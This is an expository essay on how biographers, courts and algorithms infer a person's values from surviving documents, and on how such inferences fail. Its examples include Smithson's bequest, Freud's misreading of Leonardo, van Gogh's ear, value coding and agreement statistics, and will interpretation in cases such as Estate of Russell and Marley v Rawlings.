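# Inferring a person's values from a finite documentary record, and how such inferences fail

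## What it means to infer someone's values from documents

A person's values are the things they care about for their own sake, and how they trade those things off against each other. Nobody can observe values directly. When a person is dead or can no longer answer, anyone who wants to know their values has to infer them from the surviving record of letters, diaries, accounts, signed legal documents and logged choices. Biographers have done this since antiquity, and judges do something similar when they read a will. For about 25 years, computer scientists have also written algorithms that try to infer values from lists of choices. Here, "interpreter" means any person or algorithm that draws such an inference.

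### A will with one unexplained gift

James Smithson, an English chemist and mineralogist and the illegitimate son of a duke, wrote out his will by hand in October 1826 and died in Genoa in 1829. In *The Will of James Smithson* he left £100 a year to a former servant, John Fitall, citing Fitall's "attachment & fidelity", his long care of Smithson's belongings, and Smithson's own "having done but very little for him". He left the income from nearly everything else to a nephew for life, and the capital to any children the nephew might have, "legitimate or illegitimate". If that line failed, everything would go to the United States, to found at Washington "an Establishment for the increase & diffusion of knowledge among men" under the name of the Smithsonian Institution. Smithson gave no reason for this last gift. The nephew died unmarried in 1835, and about £100,000 went to a country Smithson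 had never visited.

A fire in January 1865 destroyed most of what James Smithson left behind, and the surviving evidence fits several accounts of what he cared about. He clearly loved science, and once ran more than 250 experiments on no more than half a cubic inch of tabasheer, a substance found inside bamboo canes. He also wanted to be remembered, and wrote in one manuscript that "My name shall live in the memory of man" after his father's family titles were forgotten. He may also have resented the Royal Society, since he had once planned to leave it his money and reportedly dropped the idea when its council declined one of his papers. William J. Rhees, in *James Smithson and His Bequest*, which the Smithsonian published in 1880, could name no American correspondent and found no mention of America in Smithson's papers. He still wrote that Smithson "undoubtedly felt" knowledge would have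 wider scope in the United States, although nothing he cited from the papers supports that certainty.

### Values, intentions, preferences and beliefs

Smithson's will is good evidence on some questions about what he wanted and poor evidence on others, because people use "wanted" to mean four different things.

An intention is what a person meant to bring about by a particular act or document. Smithson intended Fitall to have £100 a year, quarterly and free of duty, and no one could read the clause otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intending to do something involves being committed to doing it, which is more than strongly desiring it. A person can also foresee a result without intending it. The entry's example is a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He does not intend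 the harm, though he knows he is doing it. Smithson must have foreseen that an institution with his name on it would keep the name alive, but that doesn't show he intended it to. Senator William Preston of South Carolina suspected that he did, and complained in 1836 that accepting the money was "too cheap a way of conferring immortality". Senators also disagreed about the purpose stated in the will. Preston thought Smithson intended a university, and Senator John Davis of Massachusetts answered that the word appears nowhere in the will.

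The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Smithson's will is quite informative about his preferences in this sense, since it puts any child of his nephew ahead of the increase and diffusion of knowledge, but it doesn't show how strong that preference was. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop all reference to mental states, in which case the will would simply be a list of Smithson's preferences. But choices depend on which other options are available. In one of the entry's examples, a polite dinner guest named Erna takes no dessert when the bowl holds a single apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. An interpreter who saw only the first evening would conclude that she dislikes apples, and an interpreter of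 the will could make a similar mistake, because nobody knows all the options Smithson had.

Beliefs also make values harder to infer, because people choose according to what they expect to happen. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew this will infer a fondness for walking. Someone who takes a drug that does not work may think it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Smithson's gift is similarly ambiguous. It could express admiration for the American republic or, equally, a dispassionate judgement that Congress would take the money and spend it as instructed. That judgement was less certain than he may have known, because Senator John C. Calhoun thought it beneath the country's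 dignity to accept the gift.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler lists four conditions for valuing a thing non-instrumentally: believing it good, being prone to feel certain emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as fitting, and treating considerations about it as reasons to act. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that people judge many things valuable without being moved by them, and that they can also meet the last three conditions without the first. Kubala's character Rafael thinks professional sport worthless, but he gets caught up in a football tournament, plans his time around the matches and feels real frustration at a goal against Germany. He still denies that football is a worthy pursuit. A defender of Scheffler can reply that Rafael must implicitly believe in football's worth. Kubala answers that the only grounds for crediting him with such a belief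 would be his feelings and habits.

A page in praise of knowledge is evidence that the writer thought well of it. James Smithson's journal of 1784 gives better evidence that he valued mineralogy than such praise would. While still a student, he landed on the island of Staffa in a rising sea. The sailors pressed him to leave, but he decided to stay the night because he had not finished examining the rocks. He slept on hay in a kind of barn and lived on potatoes and milk until the wind dropped.

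The journal still doesn't explain the bequest. Kubala's test is that someone who values a thing only as a means would give it up without a sense of loss if they could get the same benefits another way. No surviving paper gives any evidence of whether Smithson would have dropped the institution if someone had shown him a surer way to be remembered.

Researchers who try to fit AI systems to human values often skip these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers in the field and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that the literature uses values, goals and preferences interchangeably. It proposes that values give rise to goals in a particular setting, and that preferences rank the options in light of both. On that account,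 a preference is indirect evidence of a person's values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) gives a practical example from InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. OpenAI asked people to judge the model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then merged the judgements into a single reward signal. No one can tell from that signal which judgements came from moral conviction and which from taste.

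Conduct may also reveal some of these layers far better than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested this on simulated agents, each with a fixed motivation and a fixed moral outlook. The outlooks came from the nine-square grid in Dungeons & Dragons (lawful to chaotic, good to evil). The study recovered 97% of the available information about motivation from the agents' actions, but 16.3% of the information about outlook. These agents kept to their assigned profiles through thousands of decisions, whereas people are less consistent and few leave a record of that many decisions.

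### From values to the record

Historians have long described their evidence as what is left after a series of losses. In *Understanding History*, Louis Gottschalk wrote that people remembered only part of what they observed and recorded only part of what they remembered. Only part of those records survived, and historians notice, find credible and manage to narrate only part of what survived. For values, the series starts one step earlier, inside the person, and has four stages.

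People's values shape what they do and say, but so do mistaken beliefs, reflexes and a lack of options, and any of these can lead a reader to infer the wrong value from an act.

Only some of what a person does and says gets written down, and the writer adapts it to a reader or a form. Smithson wrote notes in the margins of his copy of an 1826 manual for people making their own wills, and Rhees noticed that he borrowed its phrasing for Fitall's annuity. Some of the wording that a reader might take as Smithson's own in that clause therefore came from the manual.

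Which of a person's papers survive depends on accident or somebody's wishes. Fire destroyed Smithson's papers. Donaldson (2015) points out in *The Impossible Craft*, a study of literary biography, that writers tend to burn their own.

An interpreter then reads some of what survives, and can overlook documents, misread them or trust the wrong ones. Printed copies of the will have "Audley" in place of "Studley". The nephew's monument to Smithson gives his age at death as 75, so Rhees put his birth at about 1754. Smithsonian magazine's *This Day in History* gives his birth year as 1765, which would make him about 64 when he died.

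The links also determine how much we can infer from a silence. The papers never mention America. If they were complete, this would be strong evidence against any warm interest in the place, but it is very weak evidence if letters about America burned with the rest.

### The inference as a probability

In its simplest form the interpreter's problem looks like this:

P(values | record) ∝ P(record | values) × P(values)

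The left-hand side is the probability the interpreter wants to find, that the person had a certain set of values given this record. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with those values would have left this record. The last term, the prior, is how probable those values seemed before anyone read the record, judging perhaps by what people of that time and place usually cared about. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the interpreter multiplies the two terms for every candidate set of values and then scales the results to add up to one.

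An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the middle term. Suppose an interpreter is deciding whether Smithson cared mostly about knowledge or mostly about being remembered. Knowing only that he spent his life on chemistry, she gives the first 75% and the second 25%. Then she reads in his will that he wanted the institution to bear his name. She guesses that a donor devoted to knowledge would ask for this three times in ten, and a donor devoted to remembrance nine times in ten. The products are 0.75 × 0.3 and 0.25 × 0.9, both 0.225, so the odds are now even. But suppose she then learns that donors of the period put their names on nearly everything they founded, whatever their motives. Both likelihoods become 0.9, so the name no longer favors either explanation, and she returns to 75% and 25%. She revised her estimate of his values without any change in the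 will, because her theory of how a person comes to write such a clause had changed.

That theory must include what the person believed, which options were open, what the legal forms required, and which papers were likely to survive. Since beliefs are as hidden as values, the interpreter has to infer both at once. The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, stated the general problem for an imaginary man called Karl. Given all the facts about Karl as a physical system, the interpreter must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis's interpreter has every physical fact, while Smithson's has only a will, a shelf of books and some scattered papers. One way to make Karl's case tractable is to presume that he believes and wants roughly what the interpreter would in his place. That presumption is a prior in the formula, and it comes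 from the interpreter.

### What biographers, courts and algorithms each need to know

A biographer tries to work out what mattered to a person. There is no deadline, and "we can't tell" is an acceptable answer, though readers tend not to like it. When the evidence is thin, biographers tend to draw on what they know of the period. Rhees had so little evidence about Smithson that he printed an inventory of his wardrobe. He followed it with pages on the learned societies and education reformers of the day, then declared it beyond doubt that Smithson had absorbed the spirit of his age. Rhees was using a prior based on the period in place of evidence about Smithson himself. Freud, whom Donaldson quotes, thought biographers were condemned to "hiding a lack of understanding".

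The other remedy is more evidence. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Man in Full*, Smithson had usually been pictured as a dejected recluse who chose America to spite England. The historian Heather Ewing spent six years going through letters, diaries, bank ledgers and police records across Europe, and described an ambitious, exuberant man with progressive politics. Her account kept spite as a probable reason he passed over the Royal Society, but gave it much less weight. In *Why This Wealthy British Scientist Saw So Much Potential*, Ewing traces the gift to the late eighteenth century's "culture of improvement" and says the Smithsonian seems to have existed inside Smithson all along. That last claim needs strong evidence, because a biographer who knows how the story ended can easily read the ending back into the life.

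A court has to answer only the narrower question of what should happen to the property. It must decide even when the testator, the person who made the will, is hard to understand, but it can ignore much of what interests a biographer. The English Court of Chancery could release Smithson's fortune to the United States without deciding whether he loved knowledge, fame or neither. When the wording of a will doesn't settle a question, courts use default rules and, within limits, evidence from outside the will. Smithson wrote one such fallback into his own will. If his nephew failed to say how the nephew's children should share the estate, the Lord Chancellor was to divide it as he judged proper. Congress had to decide what an "establishment" for knowledge might be, and did not reach a compromise among several plans until 1846.

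An algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an agent's choices. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it, and it stands in for values. Steinhardt and Evans write the problem in the same Bayesian form as above, with a prior over reward functions and a likelihood for each action. The method suits tasks such as parking a car, where a computer can log every situation and every movement of the wheel. Steinhardt and Evans also count history books as a rich source of data on human behaviour, but someone has to divide a book's contents into situations and actions. With little data, a Bayesian algorithm returns something close to its prior, which reflects its designers' assumptions. Unless they have it report its uncertainty, the output looks the same as an answer based on plenty of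 data. To run one on Smithson's will, a programmer would first have to list the gifts Smithson considered and rejected, and only the one to the Royal Society is known.

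## How biographers work from papers to values

Biographers usually start with papers rather than a list of choices, and much of their work, beginning with finding the papers, comes before any claim about values. In Commonplace's *Biography and Pseudobiography*, a biographer of Edgar Allan Poe, Harry Houdini and Samuel Morse advises colleagues to trust no index or catalogue. The Library of Congress holds the business records of John Allan, the merchant who raised Poe, and its staff had copied every reference to Poe onto a separate reel of microfilm. The biographer read the film, then asked for the boxes too. The rest of the papers never named Poe, but they were full of details about the household he grew up in, including the expensive furniture he lost when Allan disinherited him, Allan's tightfistedness, and Mrs Allan's illnesses. The biographer took them as a record of the neglect that Poe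 resented all his life.

One biographer files copies of letters both by date and by topic, because a single letter can be evidence about its writer's health, money and feelings about a sister.

### Dates, authors and readers

Dates matter because people's values change. In 1508, Leonardo da Vinci described one of his notebooks as "a collection without order". Later editors sorted his notes by subject, which put remarks written thirty years apart side by side. A 1965 review in The New York Review of Books describes how the scholar Carlo Pedretti redated many of the notes. Scholars had generally placed the *Treatise on Painting*, which an heir compiled after Leonardo's death, in his first years in Milan, when he painted *The Last Supper*. Much of it turned out to come from Leonardo's fifties, which makes it harder to believe, as Sigmund Freud and others did, that he more or less gave up art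 for science.

Pedretti also made a convincing case that the compiler was Leonardo's companion Francesco Melzi, who used Leonardo's own system of marking each note and cancelling the mark once he had copied it. This gave scholars more reason to trust a text that some had neglected as apocryphal. A false attribution can instead lead readers to trust a text too much. Donaldson recounts that Thomas Hardy wrote his own life story to be published after his death under his widow's name. Readers who believed the title page would have taken Hardy's view of himself as independent evidence.

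Biographers also ask who each document was for. On 23 December 1888, in Arles, Vincent van Gogh cut off his left ear. The scholarly edition Van Gogh Letters quotes a letter his brother Theo wrote a week later to his fiancée, Jo Bonger, in which he said that there was little hope and that the thought of Vincent dying broke his heart. He added that his mother knew only that Vincent was ill and confused. A biographer who had only Theo's letters to his mother would badly underestimate how frightened Theo was.

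### Comparing witnesses

The painter Paul Gauguin was staying with van Gogh at the time and left two accounts of that evening. Within days he described it to a friend, Émile Bernard, whose summary says that van Gogh ran after Gauguin in the street and spoke strangely, but mentions no attack. In his 1903 memoir, Gauguin wrote that van Gogh rushed at him with an open razor. Van Gogh Letters treats the later version as partly true, although many scholars have doubted Gauguin's reliability. Bernard's summary can't confirm either version, because all he knew came from Gauguin.

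Witnesses also disagreed about the injury. Gauguin, the hospital doctor Félix Rey and a policeman, who were involved at the time, reported that van Gogh cut off the whole ear. Jo Bonger, the painter Paul Signac and the son of another of van Gogh's doctors later said he cut off only the lower part. Counting the witnesses on each side would not have settled the question. Then a researcher found a letter from Rey to the novelist Irving Stone, with two drawings, which showed that the whole ear was gone.

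When later writers copy from each other, a claim can seem to have independent support that it lacks. Donaldson gives the example of F. Scott Fitzgerald's biographers, who had a few certifiable facts about Zelda Fitzgerald's 1924 "affair" with a French aviator. Each biographer added a little, and the story grew without new evidence.

### Costly acts and cheap words

Biographers generally give more weight to what a person gave up for something than to the person's praise of it. The probability formula shows why, because the weight of evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one account of someone's values than under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten devoted husbands would praise their wives lavishly in print, and so would six in ten dutiful ones. The praise then multiplies the odds of devotion by only 1.5. Suppose also that one in ten devoted widowers would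 move to be near his wife's grave, compared with one in two hundred dutiful widowers. Most devoted widowers would not move, but a move multiplies the odds of devotion by 20.

John Stuart Mill called his wife, Harriet Taylor, a genius, and many readers have put this down to love. After she died in Avignon in 1858, he bought a house near the cemetery and spent much of the rest of his life there. The house is excellent evidence that he was devoted to her, but it has no bearing on whether she was a genius. The Common Reader, a blog about literature and biography, suggests treating Mill's views on her genius as about 70% accurate. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sensible: Mill probably overstated her gifts, but later readers know almost nothing of what the couple discussed in their evenings.

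A sacrifice is evidence of a person's values only if it was a sacrifice for that particular person. James Smithson gave up comfort and faced some danger when he spent a night on Staffa. His famous bequest to the United States took nothing from him during his lifetime, so by this standard it is weaker evidence of how much he cared about knowledge.

### Freud, Leonardo and the wrong bird

Freud's 1910 study of Leonardo shows how much can depend on one badly checked document. Leonardo wrote in his scientific notes that he remembered lying in his cradle when a bird came down, opened his mouth with its tail and struck him inside the lips with it several times. Freud knew the passage from German translations, which mistranslated the bird as a vulture.

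Freud argued that the memory was a later fantasy and that the bird stood for Leonardo's mother. The ancient Egyptians wrote "mother" with the picture of a vulture, and the Church Fathers had used a legend that vultures conceive without males to make the virgin birth easier to believe. Freud thought Leonardo probably knew some of this lore and saw himself as a vulture's child, with a mother and no father. He concluded that Leonardo had spent his first years alone with his unmarried mother, Caterina, who loved him too intensely. In Freud's account, her love fixed Leonardo's desires on her and made him homosexual, and his early sexual curiosity turned into a passion for research. Freud also believed that Leonardo rejected authority and abandoned so many paintings because his father had been absent, and that years later the Mona Lisa's smile reminded him of Caterina's.

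Leonardo had written *nibio*, which means "kite". The art historian Eric Maclagan pointed out the mistake in 1923. According to teaching notes from UCLouvain, a Belgian university, the kite has no role in Egyptian mythology, and the Church Fathers did not use it to explain the virgin birth.

The Egyptian and Christian parts of the argument therefore fail completely. So does a discovery by Freud's friend Oskar Pfister, who had seen the outline of a vulture in Mary's drapery in Leonardo's painting of her with St Anne. Freud's English editors conceded this but kept the rest of the argument. But the claim that Leonardo spent his earliest years alone with his mother, Caterina, also loses its main support. The documents show only that he was illegitimate, that she later married another man, and that at five he was living in his father's house. They don't rule out Freud's story of the earlier years,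 but they give little reason to believe it. The 1965 reviewer suspected that the story came from one of Freud's favorite books, a historical novel by Dmitry Merezhkovsky in which the young Leonardo climbs out of a window at night to sleep in his mother's bed.

Parts of the study are still credible. Its first sixteen pages describe Leonardo's character without relying on the bird, and the same reviewer thought them fascinating and coherent. In another essay in The New York Review of Books, the writer also accepts much of what Freud wrote about Leonardo's sexual inhibitions, because Leonardo had acknowledged them in his own words, but finds no evidence for Freud's suggestion that the vulture fantasy was the key to all Leonardo's achievements and misfortunes.

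Correcting Freud's vulture to a kite doesn't make his method reliable. Dallas Baptist University's *Leonardo de Vinci and a Memory of His Childhood* quotes another of Leonardo's notes, in which a kite sees its young growing too big, pecks their sides "out of envy" and keeps them without food. Someone applying Freud's reasoning to that note could just as easily conclude that Caterina was cold and resentful.

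Long arguments of this kind are also weaker than they feel. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Freud seems to have known that his argument was uncertain. In 1914 he described the study to a painter as half novelistic fiction, and asked him not to judge the certainty of Freud's other results by it.

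### Thirteen explanations for one ear

Freud developed a single explanation and made the evidence fit it. The psychologist William McKinley Runyan proposed a better procedure in *Why did Van Gogh cut off his ear?* (1981), which starts by collecting rival explanations. Scholars had suggested more than a dozen, and many imply different things about what van Gogh cared about most. Big Think summarizes thirteen from Runyan's paper. Perhaps van Gogh was distressed at losing his brother Theo to a fiancée, or wanted the attention of a local family, the Roulins. He may have been acting out the biblical scene in which Simon Peter cuts off a servant's ear, which he had recently tried to paint. Or he may have been copying the matadors in Arles, who received the bull's ear as a prize and presented it to a lady. Psychoanalytic writers proposed that he was punishing himself for an attraction to Gauguin,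 or turning his hatred of his father on himself.

Runyan wanted each explanation to be logically sound and to cover as many of the puzzling details as possible, such as why an ear, why that night, and why that woman. It should also survive serious attempts to refute it, fit both the rest of the evidence and what is known about people in general, and do better than its rivals. He called this approach a partial solution.

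Some explanations do poorly on these tests. The father-hatred explanation relies on van Gogh having threatened Gauguin with a razor, but Gauguin's earliest known account does not include this threat. Another explanation holds that van Gogh identified with prostitutes as fellow outcasts. Big Think objects that the woman in the brothel was a maid, but this objection is weaker than it looks, because the explanation depends on what van Gogh believed she was.

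The explanation about Theo fails if Vincent learned of the engagement after the evening of 23 December, when he cut his ear. Theo asked his mother's consent to the engagement on 21 December, but nobody knows exactly when he told Vincent. Most writers have assumed that the news came after the injury, but according to The Art Newspaper's *Was Van Gogh's mutilation of his ear connected to his brother's engagement?* (2025), it probably arrived earlier the same day. Big Think reports that Runyan favored the perceived loss of Theo's care as the explanation. It also mentions, as a possible parallel, that van Gogh had once held his hand over a candle flame and asked to be with a woman for as long as he could bear it. The parallel makes self-injury in response to rejection more plausible, but it doesn't show when the news reached Vincent.

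An explanation that passes one test may still have little support. Albert Lubin wondered whether reports of Jack the Ripper had influenced van Gogh. According to Casebook, a website about the Ripper case, a search of *Le Petit Marseillais*, a newspaper with many readers in Arles, found fifteen articles about the murders, the last on 22 December. Van Gogh therefore had every opportunity to read about them, but so did thousands of people in Arles who did not cut off an ear.

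Dates and witnesses can eliminate some explanations of a person's action and weaken others, even when several remain. This counts against the sceptical view that no explanation is worth much because a clever interpreter can explain anything. The remaining explanations may also be compatible. Bullfights might explain why van Gogh chose an ear, and Theo's engagement why he cut it just before Christmas. Runyan thought it would be surprising to find a single explanation for any human action. Van Gogh could not have settled the matter himself. He told Rey that his motive was purely personal, and by the following May he had only a vague memory of that night. *Best Practices in Psychobiographical Research* includes considering alternative explanations among its eight recommendations.

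### Choosing passages and counting values

Even a careful biographer must decide which of thousands of passages to take seriously, and may choose the ones that make a life look coherent. The historian Quentin Skinner criticized this habit in studies of past thinkers. To limit such selective reading, several psychologists tried to replace some of the biographer's judgement with explicit rules.

Irving Alexander listed nine signs that a passage deserves a closer look, which he called indicators of salience. A reader should notice what comes first, what comes up often and what is unique, as well as odd emphasis, errors and flat denials, such as insisting unprompted that one was never jealous. The other signs are a remark that seems to come from nowhere, a story that breaks off early, and the omission of something one would expect to find. For example, Samuel Morse was married to his second wife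 for nearly 25 years and wrote voluminously about everything else, but his biographer found not one letter or remark about her.

Alexander's rules help an interpreter choose which passages to study, but they don't guarantee a correct reading. A reader following them would have picked out the same note about the kite as Freud did, because Leonardo recorded a strange memory and placed it among his earliest. That reader could also have made Freud's mistake about the bird.

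In 1947 Ralph K. White published a "value analysis" of *Black Boy*, Richard Wright's 1945 book about growing up in the segregated American South. White worked from a fixed list of values, such as safety, achievement and knowledge. Whenever a passage treated something as good or bad, he marked in the margin which value was at stake and who was making the judgement, then counted the marks. The totals drew attention to things an informal reading could easily miss, including how much Wright emphasized physical safety and how little he identified with other Black people.

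Counts like these are easier to check than an impression because another reader can repeat them, but it is less clear what they measure. People write a lot about what they lack, so frequent references to safety may show that Wright's childhood was dangerous, not that he ranked safety above freedom or art. The narrator is also partly a literary creation. Dow (2026), in *Richard Wright's Truths*, calls the book a "fictionalized autobiography".

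Private letters avoid some of that difficulty. Between 1926 and 1938, a woman known by the pseudonym Jenny wrote about 300 letters to a young couple, "Glenn" and "Isabel". She was 58 when she began and 70 when she died. According to Le Moyne College's *Allport, Gordon W*, the psychologist Gordon Allport used the letters in a personality seminar for many years and published them in 1965 as *Letters from Jenny*. He asked 36 readers to describe her. They used 198 different trait words, which he sorted into eight main groups, including quarrelsome and suspicious, self-centered, independent, and artistic.

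Two other researchers analyzed the letters more formally. In 1942 Alfred Baldwin tested whether particular topics and feelings came up in the same passages more often than chance would predict. If Jenny's son and money regularly appeared together, for instance, he could treat the link as part of how she thought. In the 1960s Jeffery Paige used a computer to tag her words by category, then ran a factor analysis, which groups the tags that tend to rise and fall together from letter to letter. Like Allport, he arrived at eight groups, including aggression, possessiveness and a need for autonomy, and the two sets overlapped considerably. Gorman and Zhu (2017), in *Modern Text Mining of Gordon Allport's Classic Study*, replicated findings from both Baldwin and Paige with newer software, and also detected new themes and patterns over time.

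Such different methods gave similar results, which makes it less likely that Allport's readers simply imagined the pattern. But all the methods relied on the same letters, so if Jenny was more quarrelsome on paper than in person, they would all have produced the same error.

### Automated coding

Researchers now use software for much of this coding. The older method uses a value dictionary, which lists words associated with each value, and measures how often those words appear. It is fast and repeatable, but it would have found nothing about Poe's resentment in the Allan papers, which never mention him. Newer methods train a language model on passages that people have already labeled, or prompt a general-purpose model to identify the values a passage expresses.

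Researchers usually judge coders by how well they agree, and they report this as kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters a lot when a value is rare. Suppose two coders each find loyalty in 10% of passages and agree on 90% of all passages. Coders who marked passages at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

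Recent studies report very different levels of agreement between people coding texts for values. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, asked five people to code 50 short answers from a Dutch survey about energy policy. The coders agreed fairly well about the topic of each answer (kappa 0.51), but their agreement about which of 20 values it expressed was barely better than chance (kappa 0.014). Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, got much better agreement from two people using ten values. They scored 0.75 on whether a value was present, and 0.81 when they also recorded whether the text encouraged or discouraged it. The study's automated coder, built from two OpenAI models, reached about 0.62 against human labels on 240 examples. The two studies used different numbers of coders, texts and value lists, so nobody can tell from them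 alone what caused the gap.

High agreement can also come from the way researchers set up the check. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o name the value behind each option in personal dilemmas from Reddit. Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of these labels alongside the model's reasoning and accepted 92%, with a kappa of 0.83. Accepting a label as reasonable is much easier than arriving at it independently, so the 92% probably overstates how often people would have chosen the same label without seeing the model's answer.

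Coders can agree perfectly on how to read a text and still be wrong about its author. Several German translators agreed, wrongly, that Leonardo's bird was a vulture. In their main experiment, Rakshit and colleagues asked language models which values they would encourage when advising on a given problem, then had them write the advice and coded the values in it. For GPT-4o, the values in the advice matched the stated ones at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.30 for random guessing. Neither the statement nor the advice is a proven guide to what a model values, if it values anything. But even a coder who read the advice perfectly would often have been wrong about the model's stated values. To find out how often this happens with people, researchers need living authors they can question.

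## How courts work out what a will-maker wanted

Courts can almost never question the author of a will. The exception is living probate, a rare procedure in which a testator submits her will to a judge while she is still alive. Jarboe (2002), in *Interpreting a Testator's Intent from the Language of Her Will*, describes it as the only situation in which a court can ask her what she meant. Otherwise the judge has the document, some other evidence, and several people with a financial stake in the answer.

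### Why judges refuse some of the evidence

Judges have traditionally refused to hear much of the evidence a biographer would want about a testator, such as letters and remembered conversations, partly because she is no longer there to contradict it. *Dependent Relative Revocation and Its Relation to Relief for Mistake*, a law review article, points out that the testator would know best what she believed and what she would have done, and that other people's testimony on these points is likely to be untrustworthy. Money adds to the problem because, while a contract usually has only a few parties, anyone can claim that a testator meant to leave them property.

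English statutes have required written wills since 1540. Under section 9 of the Wills Act 1837, the testator must normally sign in front of two witnesses, who then sign too. The Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Duke* (2015) lists four purposes for such formalities. They provide evidence of what the testator intended, warn her that the act is serious, make her harder to deceive, and give courts a standard document they can process efficiently. A judge who let a neighbour's memory override the signed will would partly defeat these purposes.

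### The order in which a court looks

English judges work through the evidence in a fairly fixed order. Suppose a widow has left "my house to my cousin Anne". The judge starts with the ordinary meaning of her words. Most American courts go no further if the words seem clear. Jarboe explains that under this "plain meaning" rule, a judge may not admit outside evidence that would contradict the will or add to it.

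An English judge will also want to know about the widow's circumstances. In *Boyes v Cook* (1880), Lord Justice James suggested that a court should place itself in the testator's "arm-chair", and the UK Supreme Court's *Marley v Rawlings* (2014) treats his suggestion as consistent with modern practice. HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, written for British tax officials, describes this armchair rule as a right to establish all the facts that the testator knew when she made the will. So the judge can use evidence from outside the will, which lawyers call "extrinsic evidence", to find out which houses the widow owned and how many of her cousins were called Anne. Reports of her wishes are harder to check than these facts, and at this stage the judge won't listen to a friend who remembers her saying that Anne should have the house.

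A court may hear the friend if the words of the will are ambiguous. An ambiguity is "patent" if a reader can see it in the will itself. HMRC gives the example of a gift to "the son of A" in a will that also shows that A has several sons. An ambiguity is "latent" if it appears only when someone compares the will with the facts, as it would if the widow owned two houses. For anyone who died in 1983 or later, section 21 of the Administration of Justice Act 1982 lets an English court use direct evidence of the testator's intention if the will has either kind of ambiguity or if part of it is meaningless. This evidence can include what she told her solicitor, her own notes, and earlier drafts.

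If a will's words are clear but wrong, the court may be able to correct them, which English lawyers call rectification and Americans call reformation. Suppose the widow had a cousin Anna but meant to name another cousin, and the solicitor typed "Anna" by mistake. The court couldn't interpret "Anna" to mean the other cousin, but it could correct the name through rectification.

If all of this fails, the gift fails too. The intestacy rules, which decide who inherits when someone leaves no valid will, also cover any property that a valid will leaves out. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, notes in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) that when a child dies, these rules nearly always give the estate to both parents, even if one of them played no part in the child's life.

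Courts leave evidence out because they doubt that a judge can always tell whether a witness's memory is honest or self-serving. An interpreter who could weigh all the evidence correctly would have no reason to refuse any of it, because in the probability formula a doubtful witness's testimony moves the odds less than a reliable one's.

### A dog called Roxy

The plain-meaning rule is flawed because a judge has to decide whether the words are clear before hearing about the circumstances, which may be what makes them unclear. The Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Russell* (1968) concerns a will that Thelma Russell wrote on a small card. On the front she left "everything I own" to Chester H. Quinn and Roxy Russell. On the back she left a ten-dollar gold piece and some diamonds to her niece, Georgia. Nothing on the card looks ambiguous, but Roxy was a dog. Quinn was a close friend who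 had lived on Thelma's property for more than 25 years.

The court held that a judge can't tell whether a will is clear without first considering the circumstances in which the testator wrote it. It quoted the evidence scholar John Wigmore's remark that a "plain meaning" is only the meaning of people who did not write the document. This is surely right about language, because a judge who finds some words obvious is also relying on extrinsic evidence, her own experience of how people talk.

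Quinn still lost half of what he claimed. Once the judge knows the circumstances, the test is whether the words are reasonably open to more than one meaning. Quinn argued that Russell had left everything to him and merely hoped he would look after the dog. The court replied that a gift to two recipients in equal shares can't mean a gift of the whole to one of them. A dog can't inherit, so the dog's half of the residue passed under the intestacy rules to Russell's only heir, Georgia.

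Russell had written Quinn a note on her address book that said "Don't let Augusta and Georgia have one penny of my place". A biographer would need little else to work out what she wanted for Georgia. The trial judge admitted the note, although he thought his ruling for Quinn did not depend on it. The Supreme Court held that he should have excluded any evidence offered to support a meaning that the will's words could not have. The result was almost certainly not what Russell wanted. But the note was not a will, and the signing rules exist partly to stop people from using such notes as wills.

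### The swapped wills

In *Marley v Rawlings* the judges knew what the testator wanted but had to decide whether they could give effect to it. On 17 May 1999 a solicitor visited Alfred and Maureen Rawlings to have them sign their wills. Each spouse left everything to the other or, if the other had already died, to Terry Marley, who was not related to them but whom they treated as a son. The solicitor gave each of them the other's will to sign. Nobody noticed, including the solicitor and his secretary, who signed as witnesses, and nobody noticed when Maureen died in 2003 and her estate went to Alfred. The mistake came to light when Alfred died in 2006, leaving about £70,000. The will he had signed was written as Maureen's and left everything to her husband.

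Marley would get the £70,000 if the will was valid. Otherwise, Alfred had died intestate and the money would go to the couple's two sons, who challenged the will. Their lawyer accepted that anyone who read the two wills together could see what had happened and what Alfred intended. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal still ruled for the sons, because they thought the paper Alfred had signed did not satisfy section 9.

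Lord Neuberger, who gave the main judgment in the UK Supreme Court, thought that judges should interpret a will as they interpret a contract. They should consider the natural and ordinary meaning of the words, the overall purpose of the document, its other provisions, the facts that its maker knew or assumed at the time, and common sense. They should ignore evidence of what the maker privately intended, unless section 21 makes it admissible.

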